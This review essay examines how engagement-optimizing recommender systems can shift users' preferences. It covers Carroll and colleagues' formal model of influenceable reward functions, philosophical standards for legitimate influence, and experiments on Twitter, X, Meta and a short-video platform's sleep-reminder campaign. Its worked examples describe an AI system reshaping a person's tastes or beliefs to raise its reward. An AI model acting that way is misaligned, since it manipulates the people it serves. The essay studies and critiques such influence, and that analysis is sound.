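*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of decisions, which specifies the possible situations, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step. Normally the reward function never changes. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*θ, and the system's actions can change θ.

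Any of these functions can score any step, so Tom's January taste can score a video he watches in December. If one policy gets the highest total score under the function for every state he could reach, the designer doesn't have to choose between the functions. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer needs a rule for deciding which scores count.

Suppose each month the app shows Tom either his usual mixture or mostly politics. A month of mostly politics gives him the new taste the next month, and a month of the usual mixture restores the old one.

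| | Month of usual mixture | Month of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Score by old taste | 1 | −10 |
| Score by new taste | −10 | 10 |

(These are the numbers from the authors' own example, divided by ten. Theirs concerns Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist.)

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning usually add up engagement as it happens, which amounts to scoring each month by Tom's taste in that month. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. By this measure, a year of politics scores −10 + 11 × 10 = 100 and a year of the usual mixture scores 12, so the system shows him politics. It would do the same if it maximized the score over only three months, because politics would score 10 and the usual mixture 3.

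Initial reward evaluates every month by the taste he started with. A year of politics now scores 12 × −10 = −120, while the usual mixture scores 12, so the system keeps showing him the usual mixture.

This seems to protect Tom, but only because he started using the system in January. If he had started in December, the same rule would keep him on politics, and push him back towards it if he began to return to football. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the system on his latest wishes wouldn't necessarily help, because by then he would ask for more politics.

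Optimizing initial reward can also turn people against what they first wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and keeps him writing even after he becomes a poet and hates it.

### Eight rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The table shows what each would choose for Tom, starting in January.

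| Rule | What scores each month | Choice for Tom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His taste that month | Politics | Rewards creating tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| Final | His taste at the end | Politics | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| Initial | His taste at the start | Usual mixture | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts | The tastes he would have had without the system | Usual mixture | Gives up on improving those tastes |
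| Constrained real-time | His taste that month, but the system may not alter how his tastes develop | Usual mixture | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | His current taste, for the next step only | Usual mixture | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged | One taste that the designer considers correct | Depends on the taste | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unanimity | Every taste he could come to have | Usual mixture | Often permits only inaction |

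The five rules that leave Tom alone fail in other cases. In the paper's analysis, every rule either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Carroll and colleagues propose their own unanimity rule, ParetoUD, which accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing by every taste the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where any alternative that is better by one taste is worse by another. Tom loses 11 points by his old taste from a month of politics, so the rule rejects it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that in practice such a rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

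The rule does permit some influence, though not always the kind people would welcome. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. The unanimity rule allows this, although Charlie is now more worried and still drinks less than he aims for.

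A defender of real-time reward could reply that if Tom's numbers are right, he is better off with politics, because he has one bad month and eleven good ones. Carroll and colleagues answer that this treats scores from different selves as comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute. Comparing them this way would also give each self a reason to exaggerate. January's Tom could block the change by scoring a month of politics below −98 instead of −10, and December's Tom could then raise his own scores.

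More data on Tom's tastes wouldn't settle the matter either. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has more energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the scores has to treat them alike, so the reason for treating them differently must come from something other than the scores.

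### The reflective self

One candidate is the person's reflective judgement, which the two-system model of engagement treats as the user's real preference. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) defends a similar standard, building on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. On this view, a man is being himself when he acts on desires he endorses, so he is not being himself if he keeps scrolling while wishing he didn't want to, even if he does it every night for years. Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires.

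But impulsive enjoyment has value too. Someone who laughs at a cat falling off a shelf has had a good moment, even if he wouldn't defend it later. Brown allows that spontaneity may be another kind of authenticity, one that children have. The best reply is that reflective preferences can include an evening of silly videos, so judging by them counts only against enjoyment that a person would rather not want. This works less well for someone who is too disapproving of pleasure when he reflects.

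In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein judge attempts to steer people's choices by "purified" preferences, roughly those people would have without flaws in their reasoning. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that this conflicts with a finding of behavioural economics, that people have no stable ranking of their options. Brown accepts that people construct some preferences only when someone asks, as when a lawyer realises she would rather paint only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. But he argues that people still need to know themselves to construct good preferences, since it would be strange to make oneself into someone suited to pursuits one naturally avoids. Reflection can therefore be better or worse informed, even if it doesn't uncover a fixed answer.

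Neither reply deals with change over time. By December, Tom has reflected on his politics, probably more than he ever did on football, and he endorses them. System 2 can settle a conflict between his impulses and his reflective judgment on one evening, but over the year his reflective judgment itself has changed. A perfectly informed and impartial Tom might be able to choose between the earlier judgment and the later one. But nobody can reach such a state, as Carroll and colleagues point out, so a platform can't use that Tom's choice as its standard.

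### What would have happened anyway

Another standard is the preferences Tom would have developed without the app. The app would then deserve credit or blame only for the difference between those preferences and his actual ones. People also change without recommendations. If an election was coming and Tom's friends were all arguing about it, he might have taken up politics anyway. Dean and Morgenstern instead measure a feed's performance by its closeness to a user's initial preferences, which would hold Tom to his January taste. In proposing penalties on induced shifts in 2022, Carroll and colleagues warned against a system that actively keeps preferences static.

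No feed is neutral. Researchers have compared recommenders with chronological feeds, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. A chronological feed might be full of political posts from Tom's cousin. A random feed would mostly show him whatever is most common in the catalogue. Without the app, he might have watched television news, where editors choose the stories. Tom's numbers have the same problem, because they rest on the assumption that football and cookery videos have no effect, although an algorithm chose those too. Kanwal and Tran conclude that governing influence responsibly is a more realistic goal than neutrality.

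A baseline can be useful even if it isn't neutral. If Tom's feed looks worse than all four alternatives, it hardly matters which one is the right baseline. If it looks worse than only one, the comparison shows that the judgment depends on choosing that baseline.

It is harder to explain why the standard should be the life a person would have had without the system. Without it, a shy man might never have discovered that he loved choral singing. Changing the person may even be the purpose of a teaching program or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper therefore also describes an ideal standard, based on how someone's preferences would develop if he knew everything and had full control over the process. Under this standard, how he changes matters as well as what he changes into.

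### How the change came about

Diana's case may seem different from Bob's because she shook off her tiredness, whereas something influenced him. Writers on nudging have tried to capture this difference by asking whether people approve of the influence. The simplest test is whether a nudge leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy either way. Tom would end the year content with whichever topic the app had shown him, politics or football.

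People may approve of such a nudge only because it changed their values, so the philosopher Richard Pettigrew looks for an alternative. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, his test requires the person to approve both before and after the nudge, each time using an overall utility that gives some weight to his other selves. Suppose that Tom takes a weighted average of his two tastes. A year of politics scores −120 by the old taste and 120 by the new one, while a year of the usual mixture scores 12 and −120. The usual mixture wins only if the old taste gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight. Carroll and colleagues consider the approach a significant step forward, but say it remains unclear how to choose the weights in practice.

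Checking that a person approves both before and after a change still leaves out how the change happened. *Constructive Alignment* also limits how a system may change people while it tries to improve their well-being. One limit applies to conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which range from momentary wants through goals and identity to values. Another applies to how much the person would regret the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they end up with. A system could stay within both limits and still convert Tom, who by December has no regrets and whose viewing, party membership and principles all agree. Kanwal and Tran also require that a person's beliefs stay well grounded and that manipulation stay within bounds, and an objection to Tom's conversion would have to rest mainly on those requirements.

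*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly distinguishes "legitimate" changes in moral preferences, which a system should follow, from changes it might ignore. For example, the system should follow a change that reflects well-formed preferences, but perhaps not one that occurs because people have stopped considering all the information in front of them. Telling these apart requires knowing what caused the change.

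Tom could also judge in advance the methods a feed uses to change his preferences. In January he might be happy for it to introduce him to new subjects, but not for it to use his anger to keep him watching. Students agree to something similar when they enrol on a course without knowing what they will think at the end of it. Tom would have to decide before the feed could influence his answer, because it might also change his view of which methods are fair.

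This standard can distinguish Bob from Diana, which no rule based only on their scores can do. But applying it requires evidence that platforms mostly lack. The app's logs show that Tom watched more politics after seeing more of it, and the logs might look much the same if good arguments had persuaded him.

### Who decides?

If someone other than Tom applies these standards, he can object that his evenings are his own business. Outsiders already make such judgements. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) offers publishers a way to steer recommendations towards goals such as diversity or editorial values while preserving engagement. Readers may benefit, but the publisher chooses the goals.

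Defenders of outside judgement can point out that schools and anti-smoking campaigns shape preferences deliberately and with wide support, and that a platform influences Tom whatever it does. But that doesn't entitle the platform to steer him towards its own ideal. *Why Not Nudge?*, Behavioral Scientist's review of a book by Sunstein, argues that people learn from mistakes, so others should let them make some but try to prevent the big ones. By that standard, a platform could stop showing dieting videos to a teenager with an eating disorder and still leave Tom to his commentators. Sunstein's answer to people who distrust whoever does the nudging, according to the review, is that all nudges should be transparent.

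The alternative is to leave the choice to users. Brown argues that recommenders would best help people to be authentic if users could control them and understand why they see each recommendation. Explanations matter because people draw conclusions about themselves from what they are shown. If the app shows Tom politics because men his age in his town click on it, he may conclude that he is a political person, a mistake that a short explanation could correct.

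However, Tom's preferences when he changes the settings in December differ from those he had when he chose them in January. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Obeying would put her current preference above her earlier one, and refusing would do the reverse. Experiments can show how often people stand by such requests, but not which preference should take priority. Asking people what they want also affects what they want. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though the odds are the same. The wording of a settings page could have a similar effect.

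The best reply is that users' control doesn't have to be perfect to be better than the alternatives, because users can usually notice and correct their own mistakes more easily than a platform's. A service could also divide control between a user's earlier and later selves. It could let Alice tighten a limit at once but make her wait to loosen it, for a week or whatever period she chose when she set the limit. This would help with a craving, but not with a change like Tom's, because by December he would still want more politics after a week's wait.

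## What have experiments with real users and platforms found?

Tom's example took for granted that an app could turn a football fan into a political enthusiast. Finding out whether real recommender systems do this takes experiments, and their results are hard to combine because researchers use the same words for different things. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, list five definitions of "filter bubble" and three ways of measuring one. They suggest dropping such terms and testing the feedback loop one link at a time. Their loop has three variables:

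```
what users engage with ──► what the system shows ──► what users think
          ▲                                                  │
          └──────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

Researchers can test each step of the feedback loop separately, but a complete loop needs all three. Narrower feeds wouldn't matter much, for example, if they didn't change anyone's views. The algorithm controls only the step from engagement to what the system shows. The other two depend on psychology and on everything else in people's lives.

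In 2023, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani judged that each link in the feedback loop probably exists in some form, but that the effects tend to be small or depend on context. Researchers had also measured the variables in so many different ways that nobody could combine the results to show a complete loop. Lerman's loop consists of behaviour, data, algorithm and exposure. It doesn't include what people think, so evidence for it doesn't have to show that anyone changed their mind.

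### What ranking by engagement shows people

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measures what ranking adds to a Twitter feed. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed. To approximate what each person would have seen without ranking, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

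The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much something normally varies. If anger follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the average tweet in the ranked feed is angrier than about 68 per cent of tweets in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
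| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side afterwards | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. So for political tweets, what people did conflicted with what they said they wanted, as would be expected if the algorithm had learned from impulsive reactions. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry politics. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked feed, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking serves users badly in general.

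The algorithm also influences the chronological feed. People often follow accounts they first saw in the ranked feed, and creators learn what ranks well. The audit compares the two feeds at one moment, so it leaves out any effect ranking has already had on both.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side, and less hostile mainly because it removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

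This differs from the Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which bias towards one's own racial or religious group appeared mostly in automatic choices. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, a feed that removed the effects of impulse could satisfy its users and still leave them hostile to their opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing people more from their own side. These simulations provide little evidence about what a platform could do with its full supply of tweets, because they had only twenty per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm.

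Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, made a similar comparison in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. They recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each type of feed. Posts from news organisations made up 27 per cent of the chronological feed but 11 per cent of the ranked one. The ranked feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27 per cent, compared with 22) and entertainment accounts (52 per cent, compared with 42). Its share of conservative posts was about 3 percentage points higher, and its share of liberal posts about 1 point higher.

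### Switching the ranking off and on

Ranking changes what people see. The best-known tests of whether it also changes what they think took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Milli and colleagues note that researchers measured the effects on polarisation between two weeks and three months after the switch.

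*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three more experiments on Meta's platforms, which limited reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. The paper also cites YouTube experiments published in 2025, in which short exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects. It groups the YouTube experiments with laboratory studies of simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use.

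Gauthier and colleagues noticed that the chronological-feed experiment tested only the effect of taking a ranked feed away from people who already had one. X let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could test switching in both directions. They randomly assigned 4,965 active users to one of the feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one.

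The next table compares people who switched with those who didn't, again in standard deviations. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

| Outcome | Switching to the ranked feed | Switching to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
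| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first five effects of switching to the ranked feed are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but none of the effects of switching to the chronological feed is. Sample size can't explain the difference, because the group that started on the ranked feed, and so could switch to the chronological one, was three times as large as the other.

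The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after the ranking stops. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. If those who switched had gone back to their chronological feeds, the feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no matching change in the accounts they followed.

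This is good evidence that a feed's ranking may have had an effect even if switching it off has no detectable effect. It isn't conclusive, because nobody in the experiment had the ranking switched on and then off. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also respond differently from everyone else. The groups differed in age, education and other traits, and although adjusting for these barely changed the results, the researchers accept that unmeasured traits could matter.

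The explanation also doesn't support the claim that ranked feeds polarise people, because the experiment found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take longer to shift than opinions on current issues. Another researcher, Philine Widmer, told PsyPost that the effects on opinion are small by conventional standards but emerged after only seven weeks, whereas people have had ranked feeds for years. Seven weeks of data can't show whether the effects keep growing or soon level off.

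The direction of the shift is probably specific to X in 2023. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. A platform that promoted both sides equally might move people in opposite directions, and an average over all users would then hide the change.

### Replacing the ranking with something better

Researchers can also test a platform's ranking by changing what it promotes. In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues on X, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes within users' feeds. After ten days, moving them down had reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", where people rate each party from 0 to 100.

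The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same technique for longer and on more platforms. Stray, Baker and colleagues invited other researchers to propose new ways of ranking posts, picked three of the proposals and added two of their own. Their extension, which worked only on desktop computers, altered what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample had 9,386 people, including a control group of 2,729 who kept their normal feeds.

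| New ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, moral outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties |
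| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers compare this with the gap's growth in the United States over recent decades, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year, making the reduction equal to roughly two and a half years of growth. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Individually, only Add News and the ranking that lowered toxic content had significant effects, though all five effects were in the same direction.

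An effect of this size is close to the smallest the experiment could detect. The researchers had specified ten main outcomes in advance, and only three changed significantly. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Survey responses fell from 16,823 at the start to 3,739 at the end, although people dropped out at similar rates from every group.

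If small changes in attitude fed back into the feed and compounded quickly, six months of treatment should have produced a much larger effect than the ten days in the earlier experiment on X. Instead, the effect was slightly smaller. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different rankings and the longer one couldn't change the feeds people saw on their phones. But it gives no sign of a fast, self-reinforcing loop in affective polarisation.

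The other two significant outcomes, active time and user experience, complicate the idea that platforms must choose between engagement and the public good. The new rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking apparently didn't maximize the time these users spent there. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. A feed can therefore have better effects on other people while giving its users an experience they rate as worse.

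### What short experiments can miss

All of these experiments, even the one that ran for six months, can miss slow effects. They can also miss large effects on a few people. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani point out that a feed might have no effect on most users and a large effect on a small group, which would barely change the average across all users.

Collective effects are even harder to detect, because the experiments change only some people's feeds. Suppose that 10,000 of a platform's 100 million users get a feed that halves the reach of angry posts. A politician with a million followers would have about 100 of them in the experiment. Her angry posts would lose around 50 readers, and she would keep writing them. If the platform changed the ranking for everyone, those posts would lose half their readers and she might change her tone, which would alter what all her followers saw. MusicLab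 could detect collective effects because each of its eight worlds had its own feedback loop, but the users of a real platform share one.

Stray, Baker and colleagues expect these wider effects to strengthen the effects they measured, partly because less polarised users tend to like and share less polarising posts. This is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards, and an experiment on individual feeds can't show which would happen. Users generally take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so the researchers think their results capture the lasting effect on participants.

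A null result doesn't support the feedback-loop theory, even though the theory's defenders can use these limitations to explain away any such result. A null result is likely both if a feed has no effect and if its effect is too slow to show up. If the chances are, say, 95 per cent and 80 per cent respectively, someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should raise her estimate of the chance of no effect from 50 per cent to 95/(95 + 80), or about 54 per cent. A null result would be evidence for a slow effect only if it were more likely with a slow effect than with none.

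The theory needs predictions that could fail, such as how large an effect should be after a year, or how creators' posts should change when a platform alters the ranking for a whole country. Gauthier and colleagues did something like this for the Meta result. They identified a specific reason why switching a feed off might have no measurable effect, predicted from it that switching the feed on should have one, and tested that prediction.

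### From opinions back to recommendations

The feedback loop that Stray, Thorburn and Bengani describe requires that what people think affects what they engage with. People tend to choose material that agrees with them, but the tendency is usually weak. They seek out agreement more than they avoid disagreement, and strong partisans may look at the other side's material more than moderates do. In one study, visitors to websites with white supremacist content were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to visit the New York Times site in the same month. They may have been reading it to argue with it.

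Properly testing whether people's views affect what they click on would require changing those views, which is difficult and may be unethical. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani suggest combining this test with an experiment on users' feeds. Researchers who suspected a video site of promoting violent extremism could score every video for extremity, show some users less extreme videos for about six months, and survey their sympathy for violence before and after. They could then check whether people whose views had softened also chose milder videos. To test whether engagement changes recommendations, a browser extension could engage with extreme videos in the background and record how the recommendations changed. When Stray, Thorburn and Bengani wrote, no one had run all these tests together with the same measures.

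Researchers have often tested that last link with bots. Bots that watch a certain kind of video on YouTube or TikTok tend to get more of it, as expected from a system built to respond to interests. But unlike simple bots, people get bored, change the subject and react to what they see, so tests with bots can greatly overestimate how much extreme content a system recommends to real users. Research on actual viewers, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, suggesting that they had gone looking for them.

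### The sleep reminder

An experiment with real users would have to change what they respond to for a time, then check whether their recommendations stayed different after the change ended. A Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users ran an experiment much like this, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. The platform publicly presented it as a campaign to get people off the app at night, but internally it was also a planned experiment on how a change to the ranking affects users' behaviour and the system's later learning.

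The platform asked 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and a pianist, to record clips of less than thirty seconds telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it randomly chose 10 per cent of its users for the campaign. When one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system calculated the score of each reminder as

score = usual score + boost

The boost made a reminder more likely to appear in a user's feed but didn't guarantee it. Once a reminder had appeared, the system switched off the boost for that user, so each person got at most one boosted reminder. The average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

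Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the campaign group with 100,000 people outside it. During the campaign week, the campaign group used the app 14.75 per cent more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more overall. The effects outlasted the campaign. The table uses weekly totals, which give slightly lower figures for the campaign week.

| Week | Late-night use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|
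| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No significant change |

The late-night effect is statistically strong throughout. The effect on overall use is much less certain after the campaign, and in three of the first six weeks it was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

These averages include many people who never saw a reminder. Clips reached 18.5 per cent of the campaign group and 2.3 per cent of the control group, a difference of about 16 percentage points. If the campaign affected only people who saw a clip because of the boost, the whole effect came from roughly one user in six. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's late-night use rose by 93 per cent of the average for all users, a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. The increase was probably smaller relative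 to these people's own normal use, though still very large for a single clip.

### Forced exploration

Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the algorithm data about users' tastes that it wouldn't otherwise have collected. A system that underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos rarely shows her any, so the error lasts, as it did for video B in the earlier example of two equally good videos. The campaign forced the system to explore by showing her one. She responded well, the system raised its estimate, and her later recommendations suited her better.

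In their model, the user's true liking for such videos and the system's estimate of it both lie between 0 and 1. After each period,

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (true liking − old estimate)

where the weight is larger when the new data are more informative. The system changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold, because updating has a cost. Smaller movements fall in what the authors call an inaction zone.

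Suppose her true liking is 0.6, the old estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary viewing might have a weight of 0.1, which moves the estimate by only 0.04, to 0.24, and the system carries on as before. If the campaign raises the weight to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2, to 0.4. That crosses the threshold, and the system starts to show her more celebrity videos. The model measures the quality of the match as

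match = 1 − (true liking − share of such videos in the feed)²

If the system sets the share equal to its estimate, the match improves from 0.84 to 0.96. The model assumes that she watches more as the match improves.

This account implies that a one-off intervention can have a lasting effect by changing the system's estimate.

### Did the algorithm really learn?

The researchers couldn't look inside the recommender system, so they inferred the update from people's feeds. Several patterns fit their account. The effects continued after the boost ended, which they wouldn't have done if people had merely enjoyed a novelty. The mix of recommendations also changed over the following eight weeks. Relative to their usual share of the feed, games gained 3.9 per cent and anime 2.5 per cent, while books lost 2.4 per cent and cars 1.8 per cent. Categories that celebrity fans were already seeing before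 the campaign tended to gain the most.

The main rival explanation is advertising. The clips might have reminded people how much they like celebrities, in which case the users changed and the algorithm simply followed them. To separate the two, Luo and colleagues used the identity

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play

People played a larger share of the videos the system recommended in almost every category, and the increase had no significant link to celebrity content. If the clips had worked as advertising, people should have become more willing to play celebrity-related videos in particular. Only the change in what the system recommended was linked to celebrity content. The researchers take this as a sign that the system had also become better at choosing videos within each category. People also did not watch more live streams, which are outside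 the short-video recommender, as they might have if the campaign had made them like the app more in general.

Other results fit this account less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, far less than games, even though the system had supposedly learned most about that category. The account also predicts that the campaign should have had the most effect on people who had previously been shown a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had most to learn about them. The estimated effect was largest in that group, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

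A change in sleeping habits could also explain much of the evidence. A friendly clip from a favourite actor could have kept some people watching for another hour, and they could have kept staying up late afterwards. Because the recommender takes the time of day into account, their daily mix would shift towards whatever people watch at night, which may well include games and anime, even if the system learned nothing new about their tastes. Luo and colleagues argue that habits would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed across 38 categories. But their figures for the mix of videos are daily totals, which can't separate a change in the recommender's policy from a later bedtime. Live-stream viewing did not rise, which counts somewhat against the sleep explanation, since people who were up later might have watched more live streams too.

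The platform could test this directly by repeating the campaign and letting the algorithm learn from the responses of only half the users. If the effect lasted only among those users, the algorithm's learning would be the cause.

The recommender trains on everyone's behaviour, so some of what it learned from the campaign group may have changed the control group's feeds. Luo and colleagues argue that this would narrow the gap between the groups and make their figures underestimates. They expect the effect to be small, because only a tenth of users were in the campaign and each person's recommendations depend mainly on their own history.

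If their account is right, the experiment shows one cycle of Lerman's loop with real users and a real algorithm. A change in exposure altered users' behaviour, which altered their recommendations, and the new recommendations kept their behaviour different for weeks. The experiment doesn't show the whole loop that Stray, Thorburn and Bengani describe, because nobody asked the users what they thought.

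### Latent demand and a good night's sleep

Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match with "latent demand", meaning content that people would have watched if the system had offered it. In their model, a better match always leads to more viewing, and they treat the rise in viewing as a sign of a better match, which is the revealed-preference assumption again. In the two-system model of engagement, people would also watch for longer if the feed had become more moreish, and this could leave them worse off.

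The platform said publicly that it ran the campaign because too much late-night use can deprive people of sleep. By that standard, a feed that keeps people up longer is worse, however well it suits their tastes. The researchers say that the effect on welfare remains an open question. They also suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to discover hidden demand, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of getting people to bed.

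Exploration can correct a system's estimate of what someone will watch at 3 a.m., but it doesn't show whether they are glad to be watching it. To learn that, the platform would have had to ask users in both groups how they were sleeping and whether they wished they had put the phone down.

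## Which theories have tried to join the mechanisms?

The sleep reminder may have sent one change all the way round the feedback loop, but that doesn't explain why such a loop would tend to work against people. Lerman's proposed explanation, "functional misalignment", is that the software predicts behaviour, as its designers intended, but behaviour differs systematically from what people want or need.

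She argues that people's fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike than their considered judgements, so an algorithm trained on behaviour learns to predict them best. It then shows more of whatever triggers them, and the new reactions become training data, so small differences grow. Across millions of users, this leads to outcomes nobody chose: hostility between groups, distorted ideas of what other people think and very unequal attention.

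### One explanation for three problems

Lerman applies this argument to political polarisation, adolescent mental health and sites that rank things by votes.

In Lerman's view, polarisation grows because algorithms promote posts that express anger at the other side, and users who see these posts succeed write more of them. Many accounts blame misinformation, organised manipulation or echo chambers, but she sees these mostly as symptoms, because a false story about the other party spreads best among people who already distrust that party. Once two camps dislike each other enough, a small shock, such as a signal from party leaders, can divide them for a long time, even on matters outside politics.

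Her account of mental health starts with prestige bias, the tendency to watch and copy successful people, which was once an efficient way to learn useful skills. When a girl lingers over pictures of idealised bodies, the recommender shows her more of them. She compares her own body with them and feels worse about it, which raises her risk of depression and eating disorders.

In the third case, the MusicLab experiment, people tended to pick songs near the top of the list, and their downloads kept those songs there. This loop can occur without personalisation or strong emotion. Lerman argues that popularity serves as a proxy for quality here, just as engagement serves as a proxy for welfare elsewhere.

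The three cases share a flawed measure and a feedback loop, but they involve different biases. Evidence that people pick the top item in a list doesn't show that they prefer angry posts, so each case needs its own evidence.

### Are impulses easier to predict?

Lerman cites a study she co-wrote about Stack Exchange, a network of sites where users vote for the best answers to questions. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) used data on 23 million votes from 250 communities to predict which answers people would choose. An answer's position on the page and its share of the page's words mattered most. As the number of answers rose from 2 to 20, choices depended more on these features and became easier to predict.

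The researchers suggest that people with too much to read use shortcuts, but say their results are "consistent with, but not proof of" this. People who vote late, when there are many answers, may simply be lazier. Some of the improvement in prediction may also come from arithmetic. If the model predicts whether each answer will be chosen, always guessing "no" is wrong half the time with two answers but only 5 per cent of the time with twenty. However, the share of the variation the model explained also tended to rise, which suggests a real change in behaviour.

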